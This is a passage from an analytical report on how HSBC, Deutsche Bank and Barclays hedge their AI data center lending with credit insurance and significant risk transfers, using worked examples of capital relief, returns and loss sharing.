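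If one of the four insured half of what it kept, its exposure to the project would fall again, to $53.5 million, though it would also bear the risk that the insurer failed to pay. The same loan could then be counted as $856 million arranged, $107 million kept or $53.5 million uninsured. HSBC's representative did not say whether the "small" exposure was before or after any existing hedges.

An arranger can also be left with more of the loan than it wanted if demand disappears before it has sold its pieces. In the illustration, each bank would hold $214 million instead of $107 million. Insurance is useful to lenders at risk of this because it lets them reduce their risk without finding a buyer. Nobody has reported that HSBC was in this position.

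### A rough estimate of the total

Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region took out about $29 billion of data center loans from the start of 2025 to the end of August 2026, according to the Bloomberg story in Al-Eqtisadiah. If HSBC had kept 5% of that, it would hold about $1.5 billion there, while 10% would be $2.9 billion, or 0.3% of its customer loans. A share above 10% would be hard to reconcile with the bank's statement that it is not a big player at all.

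This leaves out the US, Europe and the Middle East, as well as older loans. The US market is much larger than Asia's, so even a small share of it could be billions of dollars. A few billion dollars seems the most likely total, given the $1 billion portfolio as a minimum and Kaur's remarks, which cast doubt on anything near $10 billion. This is a guess from thin evidence, and the total could be well above $10 billion if it included loans to technology companies or to funds that lend to data centers.

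### Whether HSBC needs the capital

HSBC has cited only portfolio management as its reason for seeking to hedge such a small exposure, so any link between the talks and its capital, targets, losses or warnings is inference.

The obvious motive for the insurance seems to be strengthening HSBC's capital. The bank's CET1 ratio fell from 14.9% at the end of 2025 to 14.1% at the end of June 2026, near the bottom of its 14% to 14.5% target range. HSBC attributed the drop to dividends, growth in risk-weighted assets and its buyout of the other shareholders in Hang Seng Bank in Hong Kong. Profits partly offset these effects.

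The timing makes this motive less convincing. HSBC completed the Hang Seng deal on January 26. On its second-quarter results call, HSBC (2026) said the ratio had risen by 0.1 percentage points during the quarter, even after $20 billion of loan growth. The whole decline therefore came in the first three months of the year.

HSBC also restarted share buybacks with its half-year results, three quarters after pausing them because of the Hang Seng deal. In October it announced another buyback of up to $1 billion, according to Morningstar's *HSBC Profit Growth Misses, Plans $1 Billion Buyback* (2026). Buybacks use up capital, so a bank seriously short of it would not choose to make them.

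Insuring data center loans would barely change HSBC's capital ratio. In the previous section's example, insuring half of a $100 million construction loan cut RWAs by $55 million. The table applies that result to three possible sizes for HSBC's data center book. It assumes that HSBC's total RWAs are $900 billion, close to their recent level, and that it keeps capital equal to 14% of RWAs.

| Data center loans | Share of customer loans | Capital freed by insuring half | Rise in CET1 ratio |
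|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $77 million | 0.01 percentage points |
| $3 billion | 0.3% | $231 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 1.0% | $770 million | 0.09 percentage points |

For a $1 billion loan book, the freed capital is less than HSBC's average daily profit after tax in the first half of 2026. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the example uses the standardized approach, while HSBC uses internal models for part of its lending. Even under these generous assumptions, insuring half of a $10 billion book would raise the capital ratio by about as much as it rose in one ordinary quarter.

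A bank that mainly wanted a higher capital ratio would do better to hedge a much larger pool of ordinary corporate loans. Capital relief could still be a welcome side effect. HSBC's ratio is near the bottom of its range, and the bank wants to lend more while returning money to shareholders, so it has reason to save capital wherever it can do so cheaply. But that applies to its whole loan book and does not explain why it approached insurers about data center loans in particular.

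### The 17% return target

HSBC's return target is a better explanation, although it would affect individual loans more than the whole group. The bank aims for a return on tangible equity of at least 17% in each year from 2026 to 2028, excluding unusual items. Return on tangible equity is annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' equity minus intangible assets such as goodwill.

The group is meeting the target, with a return of 19.1% on that basis in the first half of 2026. 袁 and 曲 (2026) reported in *汇丰控股三季度税前利润增32%，港股跌超5%* that the return including unusual items was 18.2% in the first half and 17.7% in the third quarter. HSBC's shares fell 6% on the day of the third-quarter results, but KSL's *HSBC's third-quarter revenue misses estimates, shares slide* attributes the disappointing revenue partly to slower growth in the wealth business, and data center lending had no apparent part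 in it.

A single construction loan could easily return less than 17%. Suppose HSBC lent $100 million to a data center at 2.25 percentage points above its funding costs. With the previous section's assumptions of a 130% risk weight, a 14% capital ratio, a 5% interest rate and 25% tax, the loan would tie up $18.2 million of capital and earn about $2.4 million after tax, a return of 13%.

If HSBC insured half the loan for a premium of 1% a year, its after-tax earnings would drop to about $1.7 million, but the capital required would drop to $10.5 million, so the return on that capital would rise to about 16%. These figures leave out running costs, expected losses and the fee the bank earns for arranging the loan. The fee might be enough to take the return past 17%.

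This would give the people who approve individual loans good reason to want insurance, even though the effect on HSBC as a whole would be tiny. HSBC said on the second-quarter call that all four of its businesses had returns above 18%. A new loan returning 13% would lower the average return of the business that made it, and its managers would presumably try to avoid that. Nothing public shows that HSBC's managers made this calculation for the loans it discussed with insurers.

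### Limits, clients and the cost of one bad loan

HSBC's internal limits could explain the talks even if it has plenty of capital. The bank does not appear to publish a cap on data center lending, but a bank that expects little growth for itself in the business might well set a low cap. A few large loans could fill it quickly. DayOne, the Singapore developer, was seeking a single loan of up to $7 billion. A bank that took 5% of a $7 billion loan would hold $350 million, and three such loans would bring its total to more than $1 billion.

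In that case, HSBC could need a hedge even though its exposure is small. The exposure might be small partly because HSBC strictly limits it, and insurance would be one of the ways it stays within the limit. The IACPM survey found that most banks that buy credit insurance do so at least partly to stay within their exposure limits.

HSBC might also want to keep lending to data center companies because of its other business with them. It told investors that customers it serves in more than one country generate 85% of client revenue in its corporate and institutional bank. A developer building in several countries needs accounts, payments and currency trading in each, and might give that work to the banks that lend to it. Insuring the loan, unlike selling it, would leave that relationship intact.

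Fear of losses is another possible motive. In the first half of 2026, HSBC took a $0.4 billion charge on what it called a fraud-related, secondary securitization exposure with a financial sponsor in the UK. HSBC was exposed to a pool of debts through an intermediary, and fraud made that exposure worth far less than the bank had thought. The charge was about a sixth of the $2.4 billion that HSBC set aside for credit losses in the half-year.

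The case had no reported connection to data centers, but it shows that a single exposure can matter to a very large bank. HSBC would be unlikely to lose as much on a $1 billion data center portfolio, because that would be 40% of the total. If the portfolio consisted of eight equal loans, and HSBC lost 30% on each of two that defaulted, the loss would be $75 million. HSBC could absorb that easily, but would still have to explain the AI-related loss to investors.

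HSBC also showed caution in July by pulling back from riskier lending in private credit, in which funds lend to companies in place of banks. Its loans to non-bank financial firms had deteriorated too. Mok (2026), in *HSBC's higher-risk NBFI loans nearly double*, reported that such loans in "stage 2" had risen 81%. Stage 2 is the accounting category for loans whose credit risk has increased significantly since the bank made them.

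These loans rose from $2.4 billion to $4.4 billion in six months, according to HSBC. Most of the increase came from loans whose estimated probability of default had crossed a set threshold, and about 93% of the $4.4 billion was still up to date on payments. But loans to such firms that were already in default or otherwise impaired also rose, from $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

The link between these problems and the insurance talks is plausible but weak. A bank with these problems might review other lending that depends on a fashionable industry and complicated contracts. Private credit funds also finance AI projects, so the two kinds of lending may overlap. But HSBC's expected credit losses were lower in the third quarter, which should have made its managers less anxious just as Bloomberg was learning of the talks. A bank that was truly worried about data centers could also stop lending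 to them.

### The warning about AI valuations

HSBC's interim report warned that the expected gains from AI might arrive late or not at all, which could lead to a "disruptive correction" in the value of AI and technology assets. It said such risks could weaken borrowers' ability to repay and reduce the value of collateral. The warning seems to fit the talks closely, since both effects would hurt a data center lender, especially one whose collateral was mostly chips.

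HSBC included the warning in a long list of risks, alongside war in the Middle East, tariffs, interest rates and government debt. Banks write these lists partly to guard against complaints that they failed to disclose a danger. HSBC did not link the AI risk to data center loans in this list. It also warned that AI could disrupt other companies' business models and raise unemployment, either of which could hurt borrowers unconnected to data centers.

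HSBC's economic scenarios for estimating credit losses also include a sudden fall in asset prices, particularly in technology, as one of several downside risks. During the second quarter, HSBC raised the weight on its main downside scenario from 10% to 15% in most of its major markets. It attributed the change to the conflict in the Middle East and the risk of higher oil prices, so the increase does not necessarily reflect growing concern about an AI bust.

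The warning shows that HSBC's management had considered an AI downturn before the talks became public, but not that this concern led to the talks. HSBC would probably have written much the same passage even if it had never made a data center loan.

Internal limits and the return on individual loans seem the most likely motives, because both can matter even when the total exposure is small. Both also fit HSBC's description of the talks as normal portfolio management, though so would a general wish to hold less AI risk. The terms of any policy could help distinguish these motives. If HSBC bought cover that did not meet the PRA's conditions for capital relief, it would presumably be more concerned about limits or losses than about returns. If it mostly insured loans it had yet to make, that would suggest it wanted to keep lending to data centers, whatever it thought of AI valuations.

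## Risk transfers to investors at HSBC and Deutsche Bank

HSBC was discussing an SRT on its data center loans with investors at least six weeks before its talks with insurers became public. In an SRT, the investors' losses stop at a fixed amount, while an insurer under a CRI policy keeps paying its share of every loss. This difference matters most when several loans default at once.

### How an SRT works

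The bank first chooses a pool of loans. The running example is an invented pool of eight $125 million data center loans, or $1 billion in total.

The contract then divides the pool's potential losses into slices, called tranches. Investors take the first-loss tranche, which absorbs losses before any other slice, and the bank normally keeps the rest. The investors' slice is usually 5% to 15% of the pool, according to 信報's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*, a November 2026 article from the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Deutsche Bank originally planned to sell about $320 million of protection on $4 billion of corporate loans, or 8%, in a deal described in Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank Nears SRT Deal Agreed Before Middle East War* (2026). At 8%, investors in the invented pool would bear the first $80 million of losses, and the bank would bear anything beyond that. (UK and EU rules also make the bank keep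 at least 5% of the risk, which the example ignores.)

Investors usually put up the money by buying credit-linked notes, which are bonds that repay less if loans in the pool default. The buyers include pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and hedge funds. Their $80 million stays with the bank, or in a separate account, for the life of the deal, so the bank doesn't face the risk that they can't pay, as it would with an insurer.

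Some risk transfers don't require a deposit. *Deutsche Bank, Santander Test World Bank's Risk Transfer Engine* (Duarte, 2026) describes a deal for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private sector arm. Deutsche Bank, Santander, the investment firm Newmarket Capital and several insurers guaranteed credit risk on a $500 million portfolio without depositing cash. Deutsche Bank took on risk in that deal. A bank that buys this kind of protection depends on its guarantors' ability to pay, much as it would with CRI.

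In return for bearing the first losses, investors receive a coupon, normally a benchmark interest rate plus a spread. The spread is roughly what the protection costs the bank, because the bank can earn something close to the benchmark on the deposit. 信報 reported that the Spanish bank BBVA was finalizing an SRT on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies at a spread of about 7.25 percentage points. At that spread, protection on $80 million would cost $5.8 million a year, or 0.58% of the $1 billion pool.

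The contract lists the events that count as a default, typically bankruptcy, a missed payment or a restructuring that leaves the lender worse off. When one occurs, the bank estimates its loss and cancels that amount of the notes. It corrects the figure once it knows how much it has recovered.

If one of the eight borrowers defaults and the bank recovers 70% of the loan, the loss is $37.5 million. The notes shrink from $80 million to $42.5 million, and investors earn their coupon only on what is left. A second default of the same size leaves $5 million of notes. A third reduces the notes to zero and leaves the bank with a $32.5 million loss. If no borrower defaults, investors get the full $80 million back as the loans are repaid or when the deal ends.

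### Why the loans stay on the bank's books

In most SRTs, the bank's contract with investors covers only the losses on the loans. The bank still owns the loans, funds them and collects the interest. This arrangement is a synthetic securitization. In a traditional securitization, the bank sells the loans to a separate company, which issues bonds to pay for them.

The arrangement is practical for project finance. Selling a loan may require the borrower's consent, and the buyer of a construction loan would have to take over paying out the money as the building goes up. In an SRT, the borrower can keep dealing with the same bank and may not even know about the transfer. Investors also put up only $80 million in the example, while buying the loans themselves would take close to $1 billion.

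The bank's accounts therefore show the same loans before and after an SRT, and an outsider who looked only at the loan balance would miss the hedge.

The capital benefit comes from the transfer of risk. The German technology site heise, summarizing a Financial Times story, describes the investors' money as replacing the equity tied up in the loans. That is a fair description of the effect, but the deposit is not itself capital, because the bank has to return whatever isn't used to cover losses. British banks also have to satisfy the PRA that the fall in RWAs is in proportion to the risk they have transferred. The PRA's updated expectations on this took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

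### HSBC's data center pool

News of HSBC's plan came out on September 18, 2026. The bank was in preliminary talks with investors about an SRT on more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 观点网. As with the insurance talks, the unnamed sources did not identify the borrowers or give a price. They also did not give the size of the first-loss tranche, which would be roughly $50 million to $150 million at the usual 5% to 15% of the loans.

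HSBC was still working on the deal in late October, when Duarte and Baigorri reported that it had approached insurers. No announcement of a completed transaction appears to have followed. The deal may have closed privately, as many SRTs do, or it may still be in progress, since a deal of this size can easily take months. HSBC may therefore have transferred none of the risk on these loans so far.

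In mid-November, HSBC was planning two more SRTs, on about $3 billion of loans to large companies in the US and about $4 billion in the Asia-Pacific region. 信報, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported these plans without mentioning the data center deal. HSBC declined to comment.

HSBC had used much the same approach for ordinary corporate loans before its data center plans emerged. In October 2025 it planned an SRT on about £3 billion of loans to companies, some with investment-grade credit ratings and others with lower, high-yield ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Plans Risk Transfer Linked to £3 Billion of Corporate Loans* (2025). HSBC declined to comment on that plan too. The 2026 talks were new in that they involved a pool built around AI infrastructure, but because the bank already knew the tool, they are not evidence that worry about AI drove it to use SRTs.

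Transferring the risk on the $7 billion of corporate loans in the November plans would probably free far more capital than doing so for a $1 billion pool of AI loans. That makes it more likely that HSBC wanted the data center deal to reduce its exposure to those AI loans, though a bank can seek to reduce exposure and free capital in the same deal.

### Deutsche Bank's project finance pool

Deutsche Bank has considered a risk transfer on €2 billion of project finance loans, according to a summary by Beinsure that gives no price or tranche size. The evidence is weaker than for HSBC's plan, because Beinsure is a secondary source and "considered" could mean anything from an internal proposal to talks with investors.

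It is also unclear how much of the €2 billion is data center loans. Duarte and Baigorri name Deutsche Bank among the banks making "similar moves" to HSBC's, so the pool probably contains some. But project finance also covers power plants, roads and pipelines, and data centers could be a small part of the total. The €2 billion figure therefore doesn't measure Deutsche Bank's data center exposure or show that the bank's plan is twice the size of HSBC's.

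According to the Financial Times story summarized by heise, SRT buyers prefer diversified loans, so Deutsche Bank would have to include completely different loans or offer higher interest. This is one reason to expect a mixed pool. Deutsche Bank declined to comment on the story.

Several other transactions linked to Deutsche Bank involve similar amounts and are easy to confuse with this one. 吳 (2026) reported in *德意志銀行擬轉移20億美元基金貸款風險 強化資本管理* that at the start of October 2026 the bank was planning an SRT on about $2 billion of subscription lines. These are short-term loans that private equity and credit funds use while they wait for money from their own investors, with no direct connection to data centers. DWS, an asset manager about 80% owned by Deutsche Bank, was preparing to sell its majority stake in the data center operator NorthC for an expected €2 billion or more. That sale would not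 protect Deutsche Bank's loans, because it involves shares in an operator.

Like HSBC, Deutsche Bank uses SRTs for much more than AI. By March 2026 it had enlarged its corporate pool from $4 billion to $6.4 billion and expected to sell more than $500 million of notes on it, still about 8% of the pool. It had agreed the deal before war broke out in the Middle East, so the sale tested whether investors would stay in a nervous market. According to 吳, chief financial officer Raja Akram told analysts in July that the bank would launch a new SRT platform in the second half of the year to create more capital capacity. A transfer of project finance loans would suit that program whether or not the bank was worried about data centers.

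### How SRTs and insurance divide the losses

The following illustration compares the two kinds of protection on the hypothetical $1 billion pool. Investors bear the first $80 million of losses under the SRT, while insurers bear half of every loss under CRI. The figures ignore coupons and premiums and are not HSBC's or Deutsche Bank's actual terms.

| Total losses on the pool | Bank's loss with the SRT | Bank's loss with CRI |
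|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0 | $15 million |
| $80 million | $0 | $40 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| $160 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| $300 million | $220 million | $150 million |

The SRT protects the bank better until losses reach $160 million, or 16% of the pool. Beyond that, CRI protects it better, because the investors' money has run out while the insurers keep paying half of the losses.

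If the bank had eight equal loans and lost 30% on each default, four defaults would cost it $150 million and five would cost $187.5 million. Insurance would therefore leave the bank better off only if at least five of the eight borrowers defaulted. If each loan had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and the defaults were unrelated, the chance of five or more defaults would be about 1 in 65,000.

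But data center defaults could easily happen together, because the loans all depend on demand for AI computing. In a slump, lenders would be trying to sell similar buildings and chips at the same time, and might recover much less than 70%. If the bank lost 60% of each loan, three defaults would cost it $225 million, well above the loss at which CRI becomes better. The SRT therefore protects the bank well if one or two projects fail, but much less in a general AI slump.

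Insurance also has a problem in a slump, because insurers would have to find the money to pay claims at a bad time. Suppose they paid only 80% of what they owed, because some became insolvent or successfully disputed claims. The bank would then bear 60% of every loss, and CRI would be better than the SRT only if losses passed $200 million. The $80 million from SRT investors is less than the insurers' maximum payment of $500 million, but the investors have already provided it.

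The choice also depends on which loans the bank wants to protect. It can insure a single large loan, while an SRT normally needs a pool of loans to spread the legal and administrative costs. A bank can also use both, for example by selling the first-loss risk on one group of loans and insuring others.

The capital relief from selling a tranche can differ considerably from the loss protection it provides. If the loans in the pool had an average risk weight of 100%, the Basel framework's standardized formula would also give the bank's $920 million slice a risk weight of 100%. Selling the $80 million tranche would then cut RWAs by only $80 million, compared with $400 million from insuring half the pool with highly rated insurers. Selling a tranche twice as thick would cut RWAs from $1 billion to about $370 million. A bank that wanted capital relief on such loans would therefore have good reason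 to sell more than 8%.

An 8% tranche works much better on corporate loans to which the bank's own models assign low risk weights. If the average weight were 50%, the weight on the slice the bank kept could fall to the 15% minimum, and RWAs would drop from $500 million to $138 million. The formula for modeled loans also tends to give less relief to pools with only a few loans.

### Why a data center pool is harder to sell

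An investor in a first-loss tranche cares about the spread of possible losses as well as the average. The eight data center loans would have the same average loss, $15 million, as a pool of 200 corporate loans of $5 million each if every loan in both pools had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and would lose 30% if it did.

If the defaults are unrelated, the 200-loan pool will nearly always lose about $15 million. Investors expect ten defaults in that pool, and they would lose $75 million of their $80 million only if there were 50. In the eight-loan pool, two defaults would cause the same loss, and the chance of at least two is about 6%. An investor could accept that risk, but only for a higher coupon than on the corporate pool.

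Data center loans are also more likely to default together than loans in a broad corporate pool. A recession hurts many corporate borrowers at once, but a broad pool might include food producers, hospitals and shipping companies, which depend on different customers. Eight data centers might have only three or four tenants. Even if every tenant were different, many could depend on the same few AI developers for their income. Adding more data center loans to the pool would reduce the damage from any one construction delay, but would help much less if AI spending fell.

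Several other banks are trying to shed similar risks. Morgan Stanley held preliminary talks in 2025 about an SRT on loans to AI infrastructure businesses, Seligson and Scigliuzzo (2025) reported that December. By May 2026, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank SMBC were exploring private debt sales and risk transfers, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). An investor who has bought one bank's notes may decline another's if the same tenants are in both pools, even if the loans are good.

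There will probably be more such pools. Bloomberg's research arm estimates that total investment in AI infrastructure could approach $9 trillion by 2031, and expects the need for outside financing to rise further in 2027, 信報財經新聞 reported. Banks that finance some of this investment will want to pass on part of the risk, possibly to many of the same funds.

Several factors could make it easier for HSBC to find investors. The investment firm Crescent Capital expects a record $45 billion or so of SRTs in 2026, and 信報 reported especially strong growth in deals that hedge AI-related assets. AI was still a small share of the SRT market in September, so many investors may have room for more. HSBC's pool is also small for this market. And a fund with infrastructure specialists might prefer eight loans to 200, because it can read every lease and construction contract instead of relying on averages.

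Those investors still have to be paid enough, and by November SRT buyers in general were asking for better terms. A higher coupon can compensate them for a known amount of extra risk. Each additional percentage point on the $80 million tranche costs the bank $0.8 million a year, or $4 million over five years, which equals the expected loss from a 5% chance of losing the whole tranche. Investors would probably want more than that to bear the risk of an AI slump, because the rest of their portfolios would likely fall at the same time.

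The bank may be able to afford the spread on the notes. If the pool earned 2.25 percentage points over the bank's funding costs, the bank would make $22.5 million a year. A 7.25-point spread would cost it $5.8 million of that, and a 12-point spread would cost $9.6 million. The bank could accept the higher cost if the SRT let it keep lending to a valuable client, but might otherwise do better to make fewer data center loans.

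Higher coupons do not make the loans less alike, and an investor that has reached its limit on AI risk may refuse at any price. A high enough coupon would also leave the protection worth little. At a spread of 20 percentage points, five years of payments would total $80 million, the most the investors could lose.

The bank could instead add other loans to the pool. If it combined its $1 billion of data center loans with $3 billion of unrelated corporate loans and still sold an 8% tranche, investors would put up $320 million. A 30% loss on every data center loan would total $300 million, which the notes could absorb if the corporate loans lost no more than $20 million. With the data-center-only SRT, the bank would bear $220 million of that $300 million loss. The mixed pool protects the bank better against an AI slump, but the bank has to pay for $320 million of cover instead of $80 million,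 and corporate losses may use up some of that cover first.

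## Barclays' search for cover on more than $10 billion of AI debt

Barclays was approaching insurers at about the same time as HSBC. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported on October 29, 2026 that Barclays wanted default protection on more than $10 billion of debt that finances AI infrastructure. The bank had spent recent weeks finding out how willing insurers were to cover the loans, according to the story, which Claims Journal carried the next day. One of the sources said Barclays wanted insurers to take more than 50% of the credit risk on some of the loans.

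The talks were exploratory, and Barclays had not decided the size or timing of any deal. A Barclays representative declined to comment, so these talks are less well confirmed than HSBC's, whose representative described the plans. There appear to have been no reports of a completed policy by early December, but this is weak evidence that the talks failed, because banks rarely announce credit insurance and the policies often have confidentiality clauses.

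Bloomberg reported that the aim was to create capacity for more lending as hyperscalers' funding needs grow, but it did not attribute this to Barclays. Its sources may have given that reason, or the reporters may have been describing why banks usually insure loans.

### What the $10 billion could include

Barclays may not yet have lent all of the $10 billion it wants to insure. The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, put large banks' business loan commitments to AI-related industries at around $450 billion in late 2025, of which borrowers had drawn only about $150 billion. If Barclays' borrowers had also drawn a third, the bank would have lent about $3.3 billion so far.

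The debt may also go beyond data centers. Bloomberg's headline called it data center debt, but the story referred to AI infrastructure, which could include chips or power plants. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate by the data company MSCI that banks lent $14.9 billion for data centers in the year through the third quarter of 2025. Barclays' $10 billion equals two-thirds of that, which seems too much for one bank, so it probably includes several years of lending, undrawn commitments or types of loan that MSCI doesn't count.

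Some of the debt could be loans that Barclays arranged and meant to sell. eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that banks that financed data centers for Oracle's roughly $300 billion partnership with OpenAI had more trouble than usual selling pieces of the loans. Many buyers could not take on more exposure to Oracle, so the banks kept more of the debt than they expected, which used up their limits on lending to a single company. Nothing public connects Barclays' $10 billion to Oracle.

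A limit of this kind could explain why Barclays wanted such a high percentage on only some facilities. Suppose a bank will risk at most $1.5 billion on one borrower and has already lent it $1.2 billion, so it can lend only $300 million more. If the bank insures 60% of the existing loan, and its limit counts only the uninsured part, its exposure drops to $480 million and it can lend about $1 billion more. It would have no such reason to insure loans to borrowers well below the limit.

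### What Barclays has said about its AI lending

Barclays was probably already talking to insurers when it published its third-quarter results on October 22. It does not appear to have published a total for its data center lending in those results or since. The $10 billion is the best available clue to the size of that lending, though it comes from unnamed people and may include other AI debt.

Barclays has disclosed £66 billion ($89.2 billion) in structured financing for non-banks, a group that includes investment funds and finance companies, according to the news summary *Barclays Reports £66 Billion Exposure to Non-Bank Lending*. Some of these firms may lend to data centers, but the figure does not show how much of the money goes there.

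The results suggest why Barclays might want more of this business. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) reported that its investment bank had income of £3.1 billion, below the forecast of £3.3 billion and only 1% more than a year earlier. Income from trading shares rose 47%, but fixed income fell 19%, partly because clients were less active in rates and credit. Data center loans would bring in interest and arrangement fees from customers that urgently need to borrow. Still, one disappointing quarter is weak evidence of a motive, and Barclays has not publicly linked its results to its data center lending.

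Barclays' most relevant public comments came from Asia, where its banker Andrew Ashman spoke about banks' very high exposure to data centers, Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September. His remarks were about the region's banks in general, so they don't show how close Barclays is to its own limits.

If other banks have no room for more loans, Barclays could be left with more of the loans it arranges than it planned to keep. Insurance would let it complete those loans without bearing all the extra risk.

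### How much insurance Barclays would need

Covering half of $10 billion would require $5 billion of insurer capacity, the additional amount of this risk that insurers are willing and allowed to take on. This is an upper-end illustration, because the reported percentage applied only to some of the facilities. Barclays would need $3.9 billion if it insured 60% of $4 billion of loans and 25% of the other $6 billion, or $2.4 billion if it insured 60% of the $4 billion and none of the rest. But it could also need more than $5 billion, because both reported figures were "more than" amounts.

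Even the lower amounts would be large for this market. The 46 firms in the IACPM survey had insured $28.2 billion of project finance at the end of 2024, and $5 billion is about 18% of that. Those firms had built up their cover over years, while Barclays seems to have approached insurers about the whole $10 billion within weeks.

The percentage is less unusual. Insurers covered about 42% of the loans and other credit on which firms in the survey had bought insurance, so somewhat more than 50% is above average but not extreme. It would be harder to persuade insurers to cover 80% or 90%.

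Barclays would need many insurers. If each took $50 million of a $1 billion loan, it would need ten to cover half. If those ten then took the same share of nine more $1 billion loans, each would have $500 million at stake in one industry. Insurers that protect lenders against default are already starting to reach capacity limits, according to Alex Wolfson of the insurance broker Marsh, cited in Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*.

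Barclays could probably afford the premiums. At 1% a year, $5 billion of cover would cost $50 million annually. If the loans earned 2.25 percentage points over the bank's funding costs, $10 billion of them, fully drawn, would bring in $225 million a year. Barclays made £2.3 billion before tax in the third quarter, so finding enough willing insurers looks like the bigger obstacle.

### How the cover could make room for new loans

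Insurance can free capital for new lending. In the earlier example, insuring half of a $100 million construction loan with highly rated insurers cut RWAs by $55 million. On the same terms, insuring half of $10 billion would cut RWAs by $5.5 billion and free $770 million of capital, if the bank holds capital equal to 14% of RWAs.

A new $100 million construction loan ties up $18.2 million of capital if it is uninsured, or $10.5 million if it is half-insured. The $770 million would therefore support about $4.2 billion of new uninsured loans, or about $7.3 billion of half-insured ones. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical bank with $10 billion of AI loans.

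| What the bank does | Total AI loans | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no insurance | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Insures half and makes no new AI loans | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Insures half, then makes new loans without insurance | $14.2 billion | $5 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Insures half, then makes new loans and insures half of those | $17.3 billion | $8.7 billion | $8.7 billion |

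A bank that used all the freed capital for new AI loans would end up with nearly as much uninsured AI debt as before. In the last case, it would have 73% more AI loans but only 13% less uninsured debt. It would also depend on its insurers to pay their share of any losses on the insured debt. The hedge would therefore help the bank grow but do little to protect it from an AI slump.

The capital saving would probably be smaller. If borrowers had drawn a third of the $10 billion, and the bank counted 40% of the undrawn part as exposure, insuring half would free about $460 million of capital at first. Barclays also uses its own models for part of its lending, which usually reduces the saving further.

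Barclays does not look short of capital. 杨 (2026) reported in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* that the bank kept its guidance for a CET1 ratio of 13% to 14%, while analysts expected 14.2%, slightly above that range. Ingham (2026) reported in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* that the bank also announced a £500 million share buyback with its results.

Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) gives a lower ratio, 12.4%, for Barclays Bank PLC. This subsidiary contains most of the investment bank but not the whole group, so its ratio is not comparable with the group's target. It probably holds many of the AI loans, and its capital could limit lending even if the group had plenty. But the group could move capital into it, and the lower ratio alone doesn't show that the subsidiary is under pressure.

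Insuring half of $10 billion would still make more difference to Barclays than to HSBC. It would raise Barclays' CET1 ratio by about 0.16 percentage points, assuming the bank has about £360 billion of RWAs, roughly its recent level. It would raise HSBC's ratio by only 0.09 points, because HSBC has nearly twice as many RWAs.

### The two banks' plans compared

The table shows what is public about each bank's plans. The HSBC details come from Duarte and Baigorri, and the Barclays details come from Claims Journal.

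| | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of debt to insure | More than $10 billion | Undisclosed |
| Loans covered | AI infrastructure debt; borrowers undisclosed | A series of project finance deals, some of them for AI infrastructure; borrowers undisclosed |
| Percentage insured | More than 50% on some facilities; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Purpose | More room to lend, according to Bloomberg | Normal portfolio management, according to HSBC |
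| Stage in late October | Exploratory talks; size and timing undecided | Early talks that might not lead to a deal |
| Other hedges for AI loans | Undisclosed | Work on an SRT for a pool of more than $1 billion |
| Public comment | Declined to comment | Said its data center exposure was small |

Barclays sought insurance on more than $10 billion of debt. HSBC's $1 billion is the size of a pool of loans for an SRT, and the amount it wants to insure is unknown. The two figures therefore can't be used to compare how much insurance the banks want or how many data center loans they have.

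The figures are also a poor measure of how much risk each bank would transfer. Insurers might take up to about $5 billion of Barclays' debt. Investors in HSBC's SRT would take perhaps $50 million to $150 million, if the first-loss tranche were the usual 5% to 15% of the pool. At those amounts, Barclays would transfer at least 33 times as much by face value. But face value understates HSBC's hedge, which would absorb the first losses in full.

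The insurance HSBC is discussing could be larger than its SRT. A series of project finance deals might include several billion dollars of loans unrelated to data centers. HSBC could then insure more debt than Barclays while having far less exposure to AI.

Barclays probably has more AI lending than HSBC. A bank with only a few billion dollars of loans and commitments is unlikely to ask insurers about more than $10 billion of debt, and HSBC has publicly played down its role. The gap is probably even wider relative to each bank's size.

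### Whether Barclays wants to grow and HSBC to cut back

Public statements suggest that the two banks have opposite aims, with Barclays hedging so that it can lend more and HSBC trimming a minor exposure. Bloomberg's account of Barclays focuses on capacity for new loans, while HSBC's chief financial officer said that data center lending was not a significant part of the bank's growth story.

The return targets also give it some support. Barclays expects a return on tangible equity above 12% for 2026, Yang reported, while HSBC aims for at least 17%. The uninsured construction loan in the earlier example returned about 13% before running costs, expected losses and fees, which is too low for HSBC but just high enough for Barclays. HSBC might therefore need insurance to make such a loan worthwhile, while Barclays might be willing to lend without it and want insurance mainly to make more of these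 loans.

Under the earlier formula, capital relief on a half-insured construction loan is worth a premium of up to 2.6% to a bank that requires a 17% return, but only about 1.8% to a bank that requires 12%. So HSBC could justify paying more than Barclays for the same cover, even though Barclays is supposedly the one in a hurry to grow. Barclays might still pay more if a hyperscaler's other business depended on the loan.

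Barclays also has a stronger reason than HSBC to worry about losses. A 10% loss on $10 billion of fully drawn debt would be $1 billion, or about a third of Barclays' pre-tax profit in the third quarter. Insuring half the debt would reduce that loss to $500 million. A 10% loss on HSBC's $1 billion pool would be $100 million. A bank can both want to lend more and fear losses, and its departments may differ in which they care about.

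Freed capital serves both aims, and its use isn't tied to the loans it came from. The $770 million in the illustration is about £570 million, slightly more than the buyback Barclays announced in October. Barclays could put the capital into AI loans, lend it to other companies, return it to shareholders or keep it. HSBC has the same choices. It could insure its data center loans and use the freed capital for mortgages in Hong Kong, which would reduce its AI risk and increase its total lending.

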